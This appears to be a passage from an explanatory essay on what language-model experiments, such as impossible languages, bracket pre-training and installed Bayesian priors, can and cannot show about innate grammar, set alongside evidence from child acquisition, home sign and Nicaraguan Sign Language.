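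Both descriptions are correct, and they are compatible if people learned the invented rules differently from how they learn a language. Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, suggests that someone might learn a counting rule in a simple experiment with mental abilities that play no part in ordinary language learning. An adult who notices that "no" always comes fourth can treat the sentence as a puzzle and count the words. So the participants' success does not refute nativism, which is a claim about how children acquire a first language.

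The scans don't establish the claim by Bolhuis and colleagues that children are incapable of acquiring patterns based on the linear order of words. The participants were adult native speakers of German, which groups words into phrases, as Italian and Japanese do. Decades of using German might have prepared Broca's area for more rules of the same kind. A direct test would mean raising children with nothing but an impossible language, which Kallini and Potts (2025) call deeply unethical in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*. The belief that children could not learn an impossible language rests mainly on the absence of such languages and on the mistakes that children never make.

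### Dupre's dilemma

The philosopher Gabe Dupre points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people who use language models to argue against nativism have two requirements that are in tension. They need models with no inborn bias toward human grammar, because otherwise a model's success would not show that a learner can do without one. But they also want models that learn human languages better than impossible ones, because otherwise what the models learn may have little in common with what people know.

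If Kallini and colleagues are right, GPT-2 resembles human learners more than Chomsky supposed, but a nativist may suspect that its designers unintentionally built in a bias toward human-like languages. If Ziv and colleagues are right, GPT-2 has no such bias, so whatever grammar it learns is better evidence that a learner can manage without one. But then the way it learns can't explain why human languages have the limits they do.

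Even if models had no preference for human languages, that would not show that people have an inborn preference specific to language. Ziv and colleagues allow that some features of languages come from the needs of communication or from historical accident. They also suggest that a small difference in how easily people learn two languages could grow as each generation passes its language to the next. A slight preference in learners could then produce what looks like a strict limit on human languages.

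Dupre describes a way out, which is to show that models do prefer human languages, but because of general constraints on finding patterns and compressing information. Futrell and Mahowald take this approach. They think models have biases that suit language and also help with many other tasks.

Kallini and Potts propose looking for these biases by training models on pairs of possible and impossible languages and examining where the models succeed and fail. Researchers would then redesign the models to separate the pairs better. Kallini and Potts suggest, for example, limiting a model's nearly perfect memory for earlier words, which might make it behave more like a person. They treat a model that easily learns an impossible language as evidence about what its design lacks, whereas Bowers and Mitchell treat it as a refutation. Researchers who keep adjusting a model until it no longer easily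 learns a list of impossible languages may end up with a model that fits only that list, so they would have to test it on languages that weren't used in the redesign.

### Can information locality explain the limits?

The leading candidate for a general bias is a preference for information locality, meaning a preference for languages in which nearby words best predict the next one. This preference is not specific to grammar. Kallini et al. and McInnerney et al. both suspect that language models get it from predicting text from left to right. People may have it because they must understand speech as they hear it.

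Some of the evidence fits well. Shuffling tokens within a wider window moves related words further apart, and those languages were harder for GPT-2 to learn. *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?* (Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater, 2026) tested GPT-2-style models on minimal pairs after training them on altered English. The models' ability to pick the grammatical sentence declined only gradually, and how far it declined depended on the language's information locality.

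Models trained on the altered languages did much worse at writing, producing far fewer good sentences, especially long ones. Janarthan and colleagues suggest that this may better explain why such languages don't exist, since speakers who could not produce a language reliably would not pass it on intact to their children. On this account, a language could be fairly easy to learn from good examples and still die out. On the usual nativist view, as Hunter describes it, a counting language would never arise in the first place, because no child's development would lead to one.

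Reversing a sentence leaves every pair of words the same distance apart, so a learner whose only bias is toward locality should learn reversed English about as easily as normal English. This is consistent with how easily GPT-2 learned reversed English. But if people really cannot learn it, something other than locality must prevent them.

The preference also shrinks in larger models. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, trained GPT-2 and several bigger models on altered versions of about 10 million words of BabyLM text. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on the altered language than on its unaltered counterpart:

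| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word hop | +32.9% | +13.2% | +1.2% |
| Reversed from a random point | +9.9% | +6.9% | +2.9% |
| Shuffled by length | +58.3% | +36.6% | +17.0% |
| Shuffled at random | +83.9% | +91.8% | +39.3% |

In the largest model, the gap almost disappears for the hop language and the partly reversed one, but a large gap remains for random shuffling, as it must for any learner. Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on grammar and more on meaning, which reversible changes preserve.

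But the larger models differed from GPT-2 in training as well as size. Before training on the altered sentences, Llama had already trained on 9 trillion tokens and Qwen on 18 trillion, so they had already learned English and only had to learn how it had been changed. This makes them more like the German-speaking adults in Musso's experiment than like a child. Their success shows that a learner with one language can pick up a strange variant of it, but not whether a large model starting from random weights would learn the variant as easily as English.

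Hunter's objection concerns the counting rule, the case on which linguists agree most. In the hop experiment, the English-like language puts the marker right next to the verb and the impossible one puts it four words away. A preference for nearby words is enough to explain why GPT-2 did better on the first. But human languages are full of rules that connect distant words, as when "will" moves to the front of "The dog that will chase the cat will bark". What they lack is rules that measure the distance by counting words instead of by phrases. A fair test, as Hunter proposes, would compare two languages that both move the marker away from the verb. Sentences in them might look like this:

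| Four words after the verb | At the end of the object |
|---|---|
| She open the letter with care S | She open the letter S with care |
| She open it with a small S silver knife | She open it S with a small silver knife |
| She open the letter from her S old friend | She open the letter from her old friend S |

Only the language on the right has a phrase-based rule, the kind that human languages have. In the first two rows its marker is also closer to the verb, so a preference for nearby words would favor it too. In the third row the object is long, and the counting rule keeps the marker closer. Sentences like that one could show which preference a model has. If a model still learned the phrase-based rule more easily when most objects were long, a preference for nearby words would not explain it. If it learned the counting rule more easily, that preference would be leading it to favor a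 language that no people speak. Kallini and Potts discuss Hunter's pairs and ask what kind of model could capture the difference.

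## What an account based on preset conditions must explain

The preset-conditions view holds that a learner can learn from experience only because certain conditions already hold in the learner, which is why a child learns to talk and a puppy that hears the same speech does not. The child's surroundings supply a particular language, such as English or Japanese, and the preset conditions determine how much of it the child can learn and in what form.

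Almost everyone can agree that something is preset, since a learner with no bias cannot generalize at all. Locke could point to the mind's faculties, and Leibniz to the veins in the marble. But the claim explains nothing by itself, because it would be just as true of a child born with universal grammar as of a child born with only a good memory and a strong interest in other people. To explain language learning, a researcher has to name the preset conditions, say how strongly they favor some rules over others, and show that a learner who had them would do what children do. The researcher also has to say whether the conditions serve only language and where they come from.

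Researchers can build a condition into a neural network and compare it with an otherwise identical network without that condition, which they cannot do with children.

### Installing a preference for short rules

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, installed a preference for languages with short descriptions. They described artificial languages using a small set of building blocks, such as "this and then that", "either this or that" and "one or more of these". The description "A, then one or more C's, then F or B" covers strings such as ACF, ACB and ACCF. The fewer blocks a description needs, the higher the prior probability of the language.

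A Bayesian program works with explicit rules, so a programmer can simply write this preference into it. A neural network has no weight that means "prefer short rules". McCoy and Griffiths therefore used meta-learning, which trains a network to be good at learning. They started with random weights and repeated these steps:

1. Draw a language at random from the prior, and generate two sets of strings from it.
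2. Copy the network and train the copy on one set.
3. Test the copy on the other set.
4. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that a copy trained in the same way would make fewer mistakes.

The resulting starting weights allow a network to learn much about a language of this kind from a little training, but they do not describe any one language.

On 56 artificial languages that were new to it, the network learned from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian program with explicit rules. An ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many examples as that program. The Bayesian program took between a minute and seven days to learn one language, while the first network never took more than two and a half minutes. It was therefore fast enough to try on real English, which would have been too much for the program to handle.

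The gains were small after training on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children. The network with the installed preference had a perplexity of 19.67, against 19.75 for the ordinary one. A preference matters less when data is plentiful, and the gap was sometimes wider with less text. Small networks trained on a thirty-second of the corpus, about 270,000 words, had a perplexity of 51.2 with the preference and 57.4 without it.

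The network with the preference also did slightly better on four collections of minimal pairs. In two of them, much of the gain came from sentences that repeat a kind of phrase, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue." Repetition was one of the building blocks, so the preference helped where English grammar resembled it. When McCoy and Griffiths set those sentences aside, the two networks scored 73.3 and 73.2 percent on one of the collections. They don't claim that children get their biases through meta-learning. Their experiment shows that a neural network can have a strong preference without any written rules, and that this particular preference is not enough to explain how children learn grammar.

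### Brackets, trees and a short memory

A simpler way to give a network a preset condition is to train it on something artificial before it sees any text. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) used strings of brackets in which every opening bracket must eventually close, though pairs may cross, as in ( [ { ] ) }. An opening bracket is a little like a subject whose verb has not yet appeared, because the network has to keep track of it across whatever comes in between.

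A model with a billion weights that first trained on about 30 million tokens of brackets needed a third fewer tokens in total to predict English as well as a model trained only on English. In smaller models, training on brackets also raised scores on BLiMP, a large collection of minimal pairs, while an extra warm-up on English did not. Random strings made the models worse at predicting English. Strings that imitated the short sequences in the bracket data but did not follow the matching rule helped less than the brackets did.

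Hu and colleagues then identified the half of a model's attention heads (the separate units that make up the attention mechanism) that mattered most for brackets. After the model had trained on English, they switched off the other half. The model did much better with the heads they kept than with a random half, so it was using parts that had formed on brackets to process English.

These models still trained on far more text than a child hears. In the last experiment of *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang and colleagues tried three conditions with only 10 million words, and tested them on the constructions that nativists care about most:

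- **Brackets.** The model trained on bracket strings first, as in Hu and colleagues' study.
- **Trees.** A parsing program worked out which words in each sentence depend on which, and training pushed the model's attention to follow those connections.
- **A short memory.** The model began by attending mostly to nearby words, and this restriction faded as training went on.

The third condition comes from the psychologist Elissa Newport's proposal that children learn language well partly because they can't hold much in mind, which makes them concentrate on short stretches. In the model, it takes the form of a penalty:

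attention score = match between the two words − 0.6ᵗ × distance between them

Here t is the number of passes through the training text. When t is 1, a word ten places back has a penalty of 6, which cuts its attention relative to the current word to about 1/400 of what it would be without the penalty. When t is 10, the penalty is 0.06, and the word keeps about 94 percent of that attention.

On BLiMP and two other general collections of minimal pairs, the model with trees did best, followed by models with the short memory. On questions, islands, binding and "wanna", the differences were smaller and less consistent, and no condition helped with everything. Trees helped with questions and binding but not with islands. Brackets and a short memory together helped with islands.

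The result for trees is the most awkward for nativists. The model received a ready-made analysis of each English sentence from a parsing program, which had learned from sentences that people had annotated. No nativist thinks a newborn has such an analysis, since a child with universal grammar would still have to discover which English words form the subject. The model therefore had more help than nativists think a child has, and it still fell short. However, the trees only influenced the model's attention. In the 2020 study by McCoy, Frank and Linzen, the only design that passed both tests computed along the phrase structure itself. Yang and colleagues tried one version of each condition, with fixed settings, and they acknowledge that other versions might do better.

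### Do the useful conditions have to be about language?

Two studies from September 2026 make it doubtful that the success of brackets favors a preset condition specific to language. That interpretation seems plausible because brackets look like a simplified grammar.

In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026), Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on one of several kinds of data before training them on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. These included piano music, protein sequences, random numbers, cellular automata (rows of cells that change state according to a fixed rule about their neighbors) and an artificial grammar with rules taken from an annotated collection of English sentences. The best of these reduced the number of tokens a model needed to reach a given loss by about 40 percent. The artificial grammar and the piano music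 helped by almost exactly the same amount. In *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026), music also helped much smaller models, whose perplexity was still 11.8 percent lower at the end of training.

Models that predicted better were not reliably better at grammar. In Veitsman and colleagues' tests, all the non-language data had effects close to zero, and even on tests of syntax alone the gains never exceeded two percentage points. Training first on English Wikipedia raised the average score by a little over one point, more than any of the other data did.

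Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, repeated the bracket experiment with models of up to 7 billion weights and up to 100 billion tokens of text. Brackets still improved the models' scores on general tests of reading and reasoning. But of twelve combinations of model size and training text, only one showed a gain on BLiMP larger than the normal fluctuation during training. The models' ability to repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a text improved in all twelve, and clearly so in seven.

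They also compared brackets with other first tasks, in models with 3 billion weights. The figures are changes in percentage points relative to a model that trained on text alone:

| First task | What the model must do | General tests | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Find the matching opening bracket | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| Brackets with extra markers | The same, with clearer clues | +0.9 | +0.6 |
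| Cellular automata | Find the matching cell in a grid's previous state | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Deleting repeats | Remember which symbols have occurred | −7.2 | −2.3 |

The cellular automata have no nesting, but they helped about as much as the brackets did. The three useful tasks all require the model to find a particular earlier item, whereas deleting repeats only requires it to know whether a symbol has already occurred. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned long-range retrieval rather than a bias toward grammar.

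This is compatible with what Hu and colleagues found inside their model. To match a verb to its subject, a network has to find an earlier word, and attention heads that have learned to find an opening bracket may be able to do that too. A preset condition can therefore help a network learn grammar without being specific to grammar, as a general account of language learning requires. But the grammar scores barely changed, so retrieving earlier words can be only a small part of what such an account must supply.

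### What a genome can hold

A child's preset conditions have to develop from its genes, in surroundings that all embryos and infants share. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most animal behavior owes little to clever learning. He says that animals are born with highly structured brain connections that let them learn quickly, and that the genome is much too small to list these connections one by one.

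By a rough calculation, the human genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. It has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, for a total of six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Suppose a brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, which is a low estimate. Identifying the neuron at the other end of a connection takes about 37 bits, so a complete list would need 3.7 million billion bits, around 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The genome must instead contain compact instructions for growing circuits.

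A later study, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, models the process as two nested loops. In the inner loop an animal learns, and in the outer loop evolution changes the genome that builds the animal. Because so little information can pass through the genome, the outer loop tends to find simple circuits that animals can reuse in many situations. McCoy and Griffiths' method also has two loops. In the inner loop a copy of the network learns one language, and the outer loop improves the original network's starting weights over many languages.

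The bottleneck counts against a long catalog of separate grammatical rules, each with its own wiring, but it does not rule out universal grammar. A principle such as "rules apply to phrases" takes up very little space, and even the 38-rule phrase grammar that Ahuja and colleagues wrote would fit on a page. Nativists have also made their proposals much smaller. As van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro describe it, universal grammar once contained a set of principles with adjustable settings, and Chomsky's later work reduced it to a single operation, Merge, which joins two items into a larger one. Merge is easier to fit into a genome, but more of the detail, such as the behavior of islands, then has to be explained by something else.

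Nativists face a harder problem in explaining how genes could encode a principle about phrases. Genes affect how cells grow, connect and change with use. We can fairly easily picture a genetic change that strengthens the link between two brain regions or lengthens memory for sounds. Nobody has shown how a genetic change would produce an expectation about auxiliaries, or ruled out that one could.

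### Does training correspond to learning or to evolution?

The two loops also raise the question of whether training a language model is more like a childhood or the evolution of a species. Most of the dispute assumes the former, but van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro think evolution is the closer comparison. In their analogy, the random starting weights and small adjustments correspond to genetic variation, the training text to the environment, and the pressure to predict the next word to natural selection. They call the transformer's built-in biases a "digital genome". They also cite an estimate they got from ChatGPT that a person would need about 2,855 years of continuous reading to get through GPT-3's training text.

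If they are right, a trained model's success doesn't show whether children learn their grammar or, as Chomsky believes, grow it under the influence of what they hear. Training would have given the model something like the equipment that evolution gave humans.

The analogy between training and evolution is loose in several places. Mutations happen whether or not they help, but a training program calculates which way to move each weight. Evolution works on populations, while training changes a single network. A trained model's weights also hold information about particular words, such as "cat", which no genome contains. Training seems to combine what evolution and childhood do separately for people, so the weights contain some things a newborn might have and a great many that only an English speaker has.

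The point about scale is sound for large models, but it applies less to a network that starts from random weights and trains on 10 million words, which a child hears within a few years. Such a network's learning cannot substitute for millions of years of evolution, although its design still gives it biases.

van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro also make a prediction. If training has given a model something like universal grammar, the model should pick up an unfamiliar human language from relatively little data, and have as much trouble as people do with a language that violates universal grammar. Jia and colleagues' results are not encouraging for the second half, since their largest model had hardly any trouble with a counting rule, but that rule altered a language the model already knew. A proper test would use a real language that was absent from the training text, alongside an impossible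 version of it.

### A brain area does not have to be inborn to be specialized

Nativists often point out that some brain areas specialize in language. But specialization can also come from experience, and reading is the clearest example. Writing is about 5,400 years old, too recent for evolution to have built a brain area for it, yet literate people have an area that responds selectively to written words.

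Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned children as they learned to read and watched this area appear. Before that, the same patch of visual cortex had been only weakly specialized, responding slightly to pictures of tools. However, PsyPost's *Study finds prewired connections in the brain are key to reading* describes an MIT study in which researchers predicted where the area would develop in each child from the connections present before the child could read.

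Cilibrasi (2026), in *Language acquisition: The development of domain-specific cognition*, suggests that the language areas develop in the same way. Certain areas would become language areas "thanks to their connectivity and their inherent properties" when language stimulates them in early childhood. The preset conditions would then be connections and properties of brain tissue, and the areas would specialize in language later.

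Language does not have to be located in one particular area of the brain. Marina Bedny and colleagues reported in 2011 that parts of the visual cortex respond to language in people blind from birth. Children who lose the usual language areas to a stroke around the time of birth can develop language on the other side of the brain.

The parallel with reading is imperfect, because children need lessons to learn to read and many people never do, while almost every child who is around speakers learns to talk. Also, the connections that prepare an area for reading lead to areas that already process language, but no earlier language system exists to prepare those language areas. The evidence about location also does not establish what the tissue does, since a constraint on grammar could be inborn and still develop in a different place after an injury. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would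 need to know whether the future language areas treat speech differently from equally complex sounds before a baby has had much chance to learn from speech.

### Speed

Children reach a mature grammar on much less language than networks need. If their advantage comes from preset conditions specific to language, they should be unusually good at finding patterns in sentences but might miss the same patterns in a tune. If it comes from general conditions, the ability should carry over to other material.

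One early step in language learning, finding words in continuous speech, relies on an ability that also works on music. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-olds two minutes of continuous made-up speech, and the infants picked out the "words" by tracking which syllables regularly followed which. Three years later, with Elizabeth Johnson, they found that infants could do the same with musical tones. But this task is much simpler than finding the rule for English questions. It would be more revealing to compare how learners acquire a rule that depends on phrases in sentences with how they acquire an equally complex rule in music or in sequences of actions.

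Researchers could make a similar comparison with networks. They could give a network a preset condition, then train it on as much speech as a child hears and also on non-language data with the same kind of structure. A general condition should help it learn from both. McCoy and Griffiths recommend building in rival biases in this way to see which produces the most humanlike learning. No condition tried so far has produced a network that learns questions as reliably as children do, so neither side yet has a working example.

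### The range of languages

Human languages share many features and avoid some conceivable rules, such as those that count words. Preset conditions specific to language would explain this directly, while a general account has to derive it from memory, the needs of communication and how languages pass from one generation to the next.

Children's progress is also similar across languages. *The Acquisition of Relativization*, a 2026 book by Suzanne Flynn and co-authors, reports shared patterns in acquisition despite large differences in grammar and culture, according to MIT SHASS's *Language acquisition around the world*. Both accounts predict this, because all children share the same general abilities and the same genes for whatever is specific to language.

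Passing a language from learner to learner makes the limits hard to interpret. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* discusses Bayesian models in which each learner acquires a language from the previous learner's output. Over the generations, the original language stops having any effect, and the learners' prior alone determines which languages remain.

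Ziv and colleagues' suggestion that a slight preference could grow over the generations is easy to illustrate. Suppose every language is of type A or type B. When learners grow up with A, one in 100 chains switches to B in each generation, and when they grow up with B, nine in 100 switch to A. The proportions stop changing when the switches balance:

0.01 × share of A = 0.09 × share of B

The share of A is then 90 percent, although learners of either type reproduce what they heard at least 91 percent of the time. Children learn B well, but a linguist who surveyed these languages might conclude that it is nearly impossible to learn.

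We therefore cannot tell from a list of the world's languages how strong the learners' preference is, or whether it is specific to language. Experiments can provide better evidence by teaching people both types of pattern, first with words and then with shapes or tones. A preference that appeared only with words would support the language-specific account, provided that participants had not acquired it from their own language. The best participants would therefore be young children and speakers of languages that differ in which pattern they use.

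### Sensitive periods

People generally find it harder to master a new language after early childhood. Those who stop hearing their first language as adults keep it, but those who stop as young children can lose it. This could be because the brain becomes less changeable on a biological timetable, or because learning a first language itself settles the brain's connections so firmly that learning a second one doesn't easily change them.

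*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tests whether learning alone is enough to produce critical period effects. If it were, a language model that had already learned one language should show these effects when learning a second, but it did not. The researchers could reproduce the human pattern only by adding a penalty partway through training that made the weights harder to change, as a maturing brain's connections might be. They conclude that the effects are not an inevitable result of statistical learning, and that their results are consistent with an inborn mechanism.

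A model's connections may be easier to overwrite than a brain's, so the experiment cannot rule out the second explanation for people. Deaf people who had little access to any language in early childhood provide a more direct test. They typically do not learn a sign language well when they start late, even though they have no first language to interfere with it, which suggests that interference is not the whole problem. In 2002 Rachel Mayberry and colleagues compared such learners with people who had learned to speak, later became deaf, and started American Sign Language at a similar age. Those who had spoken a language first did much better.

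A biological timetable alone does not explain that difference either, because both groups started signing late. Early experience with one language seems to build something that helps with learning the next. The networks of Veitsman and colleagues are a loose parallel. English text prepared them better for the mixture of three languages, and for Dutch in particular, than music or an artificial grammar did.

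Even a clearly inborn timetable would not have to be specific to language. Vision has one too, since a kitten that cannot see through one eye during its first months may never see properly with it. A nativist about language needs to show that grammar has its own timetable, becoming harder to learn at different ages than other skills of similar complexity, such as perceiving the structure of unfamiliar music, in the same people. If those skills became harder to learn at the same ages as grammar, a general loss of flexibility would be enough to explain the timing.

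### Languages that children make

Some children develop a language, or part of one, with hardly any model to learn from. Deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign often invent a system of gestures known as home sign. In a 1998 study, Susan Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander compared four such children in the United States with four in Taiwan. The children combined gestures in consistent patterns. For example, they tended to indicate the thing acted on before the action, as in pointing at bread and then making a gesture for eating. The children's systems resembled one another across the two cultures more than they resembled the gestures of the children's own mothers.

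Nicaraguan Sign Language arose when such children met. Deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another until new schools in Managua brought many of them together in the late 1970s. The teachers concentrated on Spanish, but the pupils developed shared signs, and younger children who arrived later learned these signs and changed them.

Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek measured one of the changes in 2004. They asked people to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street. Hearing people in Nicaragua who gestured as they spoke moved a hand in circles and downward at the same time, mimicking the cat's movement. Signers from the first group of pupils mostly did much the same. Signers who had arrived later, as young children, usually made one sign for rolling and another for going down. Languages generally break an event into parts in this way and combine separate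 words for them.

These cases are the best evidence that children do more than copy what they receive. An account with language-specific conditions predicts that structure will appear even where the input has none, that it will resemble the structure of established languages, and that children will add it more readily than adults. All three happened to some extent. A general account also predicts structure, because children want to communicate and their memory favors regular patterns. On this account the structure should build up gradually, as more people use the system and new learners take it over, and the Nicaraguan changes did come in stages. If universal grammar could supply the structure by itself, it is not obvious why the first pupils lacked it. A nativist can reply that a grammar needs shared signs to work on, and that many of those pupils were past the best age for learning a language.

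The order of gestures in home sign may also have an explanation outside language. In 2008 Goldin-Meadow and colleagues asked speakers of English, Spanish, Chinese and Turkish to describe events using only their hands. Whatever the order of their own language, they tended to indicate who acted, then the thing acted on, and then the action. The English speakers were not translating from English, because English speakers don't say "the girl the bread eats". People may find it natural to think of events in that order.

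This experiment suggests how to separate the two accounts. A feature of home sign that hearing adults also produce when they gesture silently probably comes from general ways of thinking and communicating. If a feature appears in children's systems and in established languages, but not in the parents' gestures or the silent gestures of other hearing adults, it would be much harder to explain without something specific to language, or at least to how children learn. Structure dependence would be the most telling example, because a child who has never seen a sentence with a clause inside it cannot have learned from such sentences how to treat those clauses.

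## What has been inferred from neural models, and whether it follows

Home sign and the Nicaraguan signers are evidence about children. Many recent arguments about the blank slate start from neural networks instead, so they need a further step to reach a conclusion about infants. Some start from the networks' biases, some from the grammar they learn, and others from the amount of text they need.

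### From a network's biases to an infant's mind

One recent argument against the blank slate runs like this:

1. Even the networks that rely most on data have built-in biases, and could not learn without them.
2. These networks train on far more language than any child hears.
3. A learner with less data needs at least as much built-in bias.
4. So an infant's mind does not begin wholly without structure.

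The third step is reasonable, because a learner's prior matters more when data is scarce. The conclusion is also true, but the neural network experiments add little support for it. The proof with the eight bowls of oatmeal applies to every learner, so it already shows that an infant needs some bias.

The argument would add something new if it showed that infants need rich biases, or which ones they need. This is harder to show, because one design may need things that another does not. For example, a transformer needs a position code, but an infant doesn't, because it hears words one after another. A network may also have a bias it doesn't need, so researchers have to remove the bias and see whether the network still learns.

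The conclusion rules out the strong blank slate, which Locke did not hold. An untrained network has a way of relating one word to another, which is more like Locke's power of comparing than like an idea. Locke could accept all four steps, and so could present-day empiricists. Dupre calls the blank slate "incoherent" and says the debate has moved far beyond treating it as the empiricist view.

Childers, Hvorecký and Majer draw a stronger conclusion, that the need for built-in biases undermines empiricism. As King reports it, they argue that the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought the mind could manage with a few laws for associating ideas, but that it needs many more inborn principles, as Immanuel Kant believed. King calls their reading of the dispute "bizarre", since even Hume relied on inborn principles for combining ideas. If Hume's list was too short, an empiricist can add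 to it. The additions would count against empiricism only if they included something with content of its own, such as an inborn concept or a rule of grammar. The need for built-in biases does not show that they include such content.

### From grammatical machines to the end of nativism

Piantadosi argues in the opposite direction. In steps, his case is this:

1. Nativists say that no learner could find the grammar of a human language without certain inborn constraints.
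2. Language models start without those constraints.
3. Trained models have learned the grammar anyway.
4. So the constraints are not necessary.
5. So Chomsky's approach to language is wrong.

Others stop at the fourth step. *Language is more than text* (2023) quotes Pablo Contreras Kallens and colleagues, who say the models show that "grammatical language can be acquired without the need for a built-in grammar".

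As evidence for the third step, Piantadosi asked ChatGPT in early 2023 to turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, and it put the right "is" at the front. He also asked for ten more sentences like "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The answers included "Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly", which has the same grammatical pattern but none of the same words. He also cites a 2007 mathematical result by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi, which showed that an idealized learner could find the right grammar, among all those a computer could follow, from grammatical sentences alone. No real machine could carry out that learner's calculations in full, so the result shows that the sentences contain enough information to find the grammar, but not that a child could use it to do so.

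Some nativists did make the claim in the first step. Piantadosi recalls that his undergraduate syntax textbook offered a proof that parts of syntax must be innate, because nobody could learn an infinite system. A single successful learner refutes such a claim, even if it barely resembles a child.

The fifth step is much less secure. Jon Rawski and Lucie Baumont objected that Piantadosi reasons like someone who knows that swimming makes people wet, sees a wet person, and concludes that the person has been swimming. A model might produce the same sentences as a speaker but work quite differently. Piantadosi agrees that his argument is not a deduction, but answers that hardly any argument in science is, since theories gain support when their predictions come true. That is fair, but a correct prediction gives little support when a rival explanation predicts the same thing. Here, the rival explanation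 is that the model did well because it had read so much.

Roni Katzir built his reply on this difference. He showed ChatGPT a sentence with a gap in only one half of a phrase joined by "and", and it chose that sentence over the correct one. Later models have done much better on similar tests. But Katzir had said in advance that this would not matter, because he accepted that a learner with suitable biases could learn such rules from enough text. He objects that models and people learn different things from the same amount of language. He can therefore accept that a rule is learnable from a very large amount of text and still reject the fifth step.

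Katzir also argues from meanings that languages lack. To check whether every boy smokes, you only have to look at the boys. But if there were a word "gleeb", such that "Gleeb boys smoke" meant that there are more boys than smokers, you would also have to count the girls who smoke. The verb "outnumber" expresses this meaning, but words like "every" and "most" never seem to work this way. Katzir takes this as a sign of inborn limits that language models do not share. Piantadosi replies that such patterns can follow from more general principles, and that experiments on how children learn these words have given mixed results. Either way, a model's success in learning English cannot explain why no language has a word like "gleeb". An argument for nativism based on the range of human languages would therefore still stand even if the argument from the poverty of the stimulus failed.

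Some linguists in Chomsky's generative tradition accept part of this case. In *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, Chesi (2025) finds that the evidence against the poverty of the stimulus partly supports Piantadosi. In a later reply to commentators, Chesi (2025) denies that the models refute the generative approach and says that their success, which depends on specific assumptions about architecture, supports several of its intuitions. Hao (2025), one of those commentators, blames the field's troubles on its limited social ambitions rather than a lack of rigor in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*. If Hao is right, the field's loss of influence is not evidence that its theories are false.

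### What a possibility proof needs

A possibility proof shows that something can be done by doing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman proposed three conditions in 2022 for using a language model to prove that people could learn some piece of grammar without inborn help. The model has to learn without the evidence that nativists say children lack, so researchers delete sentences that contain it from the training text. The model must not have another advantage that makes up for the deleted sentences, such as a thousand times more text of other kinds. It also must not have a hidden bias toward the right answer.

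The last condition is hard to check, because a network can have a bias that nobody specified. Warstadt and Bowman suggest training the same design in many different environments. A design biased toward phrase-based rules will tend to adopt them across a wide range of environments, even where the data barely supports them. If a design adopts such rules only when the data favors them, more of the result is due to the data.

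Kodner and colleagues asked what the biases of a neural network could be if not some form of universal grammar. Piantadosi calls this "deeply mistaken", because universal grammar has to be inborn, specific to language and roughly the form that Chomsky's school describes. He doubts that anyone could seriously say Chomsky was right all along because transformers work better than LSTMs. He is right by the definition of universal grammar that both sides normally use, but the absence of handwritten rules isn't enough to settle whether a network's biases meet the third condition. Marco Baroni, whom he cites for the view that language models are theories of language, also said that the models are not blank slates.

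Models also have handicaps, which make their successes more impressive and their failures less informative. A network that trains only on text, for example, cannot see what a speaker is pointing at.

A model that met every condition would show that a learner can get that piece of grammar from that evidence, so nativists could no longer claim that learning it requires inborn grammar. It would not show that children learn it this way, because they might still have inborn grammar and use it. To find out how children learn, researchers would have to compare the mistakes that the model and children make, the order in which they master different constructions, and how much a change in the input affects them. They would also have to remove abilities from the model that children lack, such as a nearly perfect memory for the previous few hundred words.

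### What people know and what they say

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what speakers know about their language, from performance, which is what they say and understand on a given occasion. As Dupre says in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the poverty of the stimulus argument is about competence, so a model that only matches people's performance does not answer it. King borrows a comparison from Kodner and colleagues, that a digital watch and a mechanical one can keep the same time by different mechanisms.

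Dupre expects models to work differently from people because the text they train on reflects grammar along with what the writers believed, what they wanted, and how they tried to make themselves understood. A grammar is a theory of one of these influences, and the most compact description of all of them together may not contain a separate grammar. Linguists also choose between grammars using evidence from other languages and from children's development, which plays no part in training a model.

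Katzir thinks models lack the distinction between competence and performance. People get lost in "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", but given time they can often work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse died. So they know the rule, and their mistake came from limited memory. When GPT-3.5 misread a similar sentence, Katzir told it to think longer, and it did no better. He concluded that a model's mistakes are always failures of knowledge. Millière and Buckner hold that a model, too, can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Katzir's evidence on this point is one conversation with a model that is now old.

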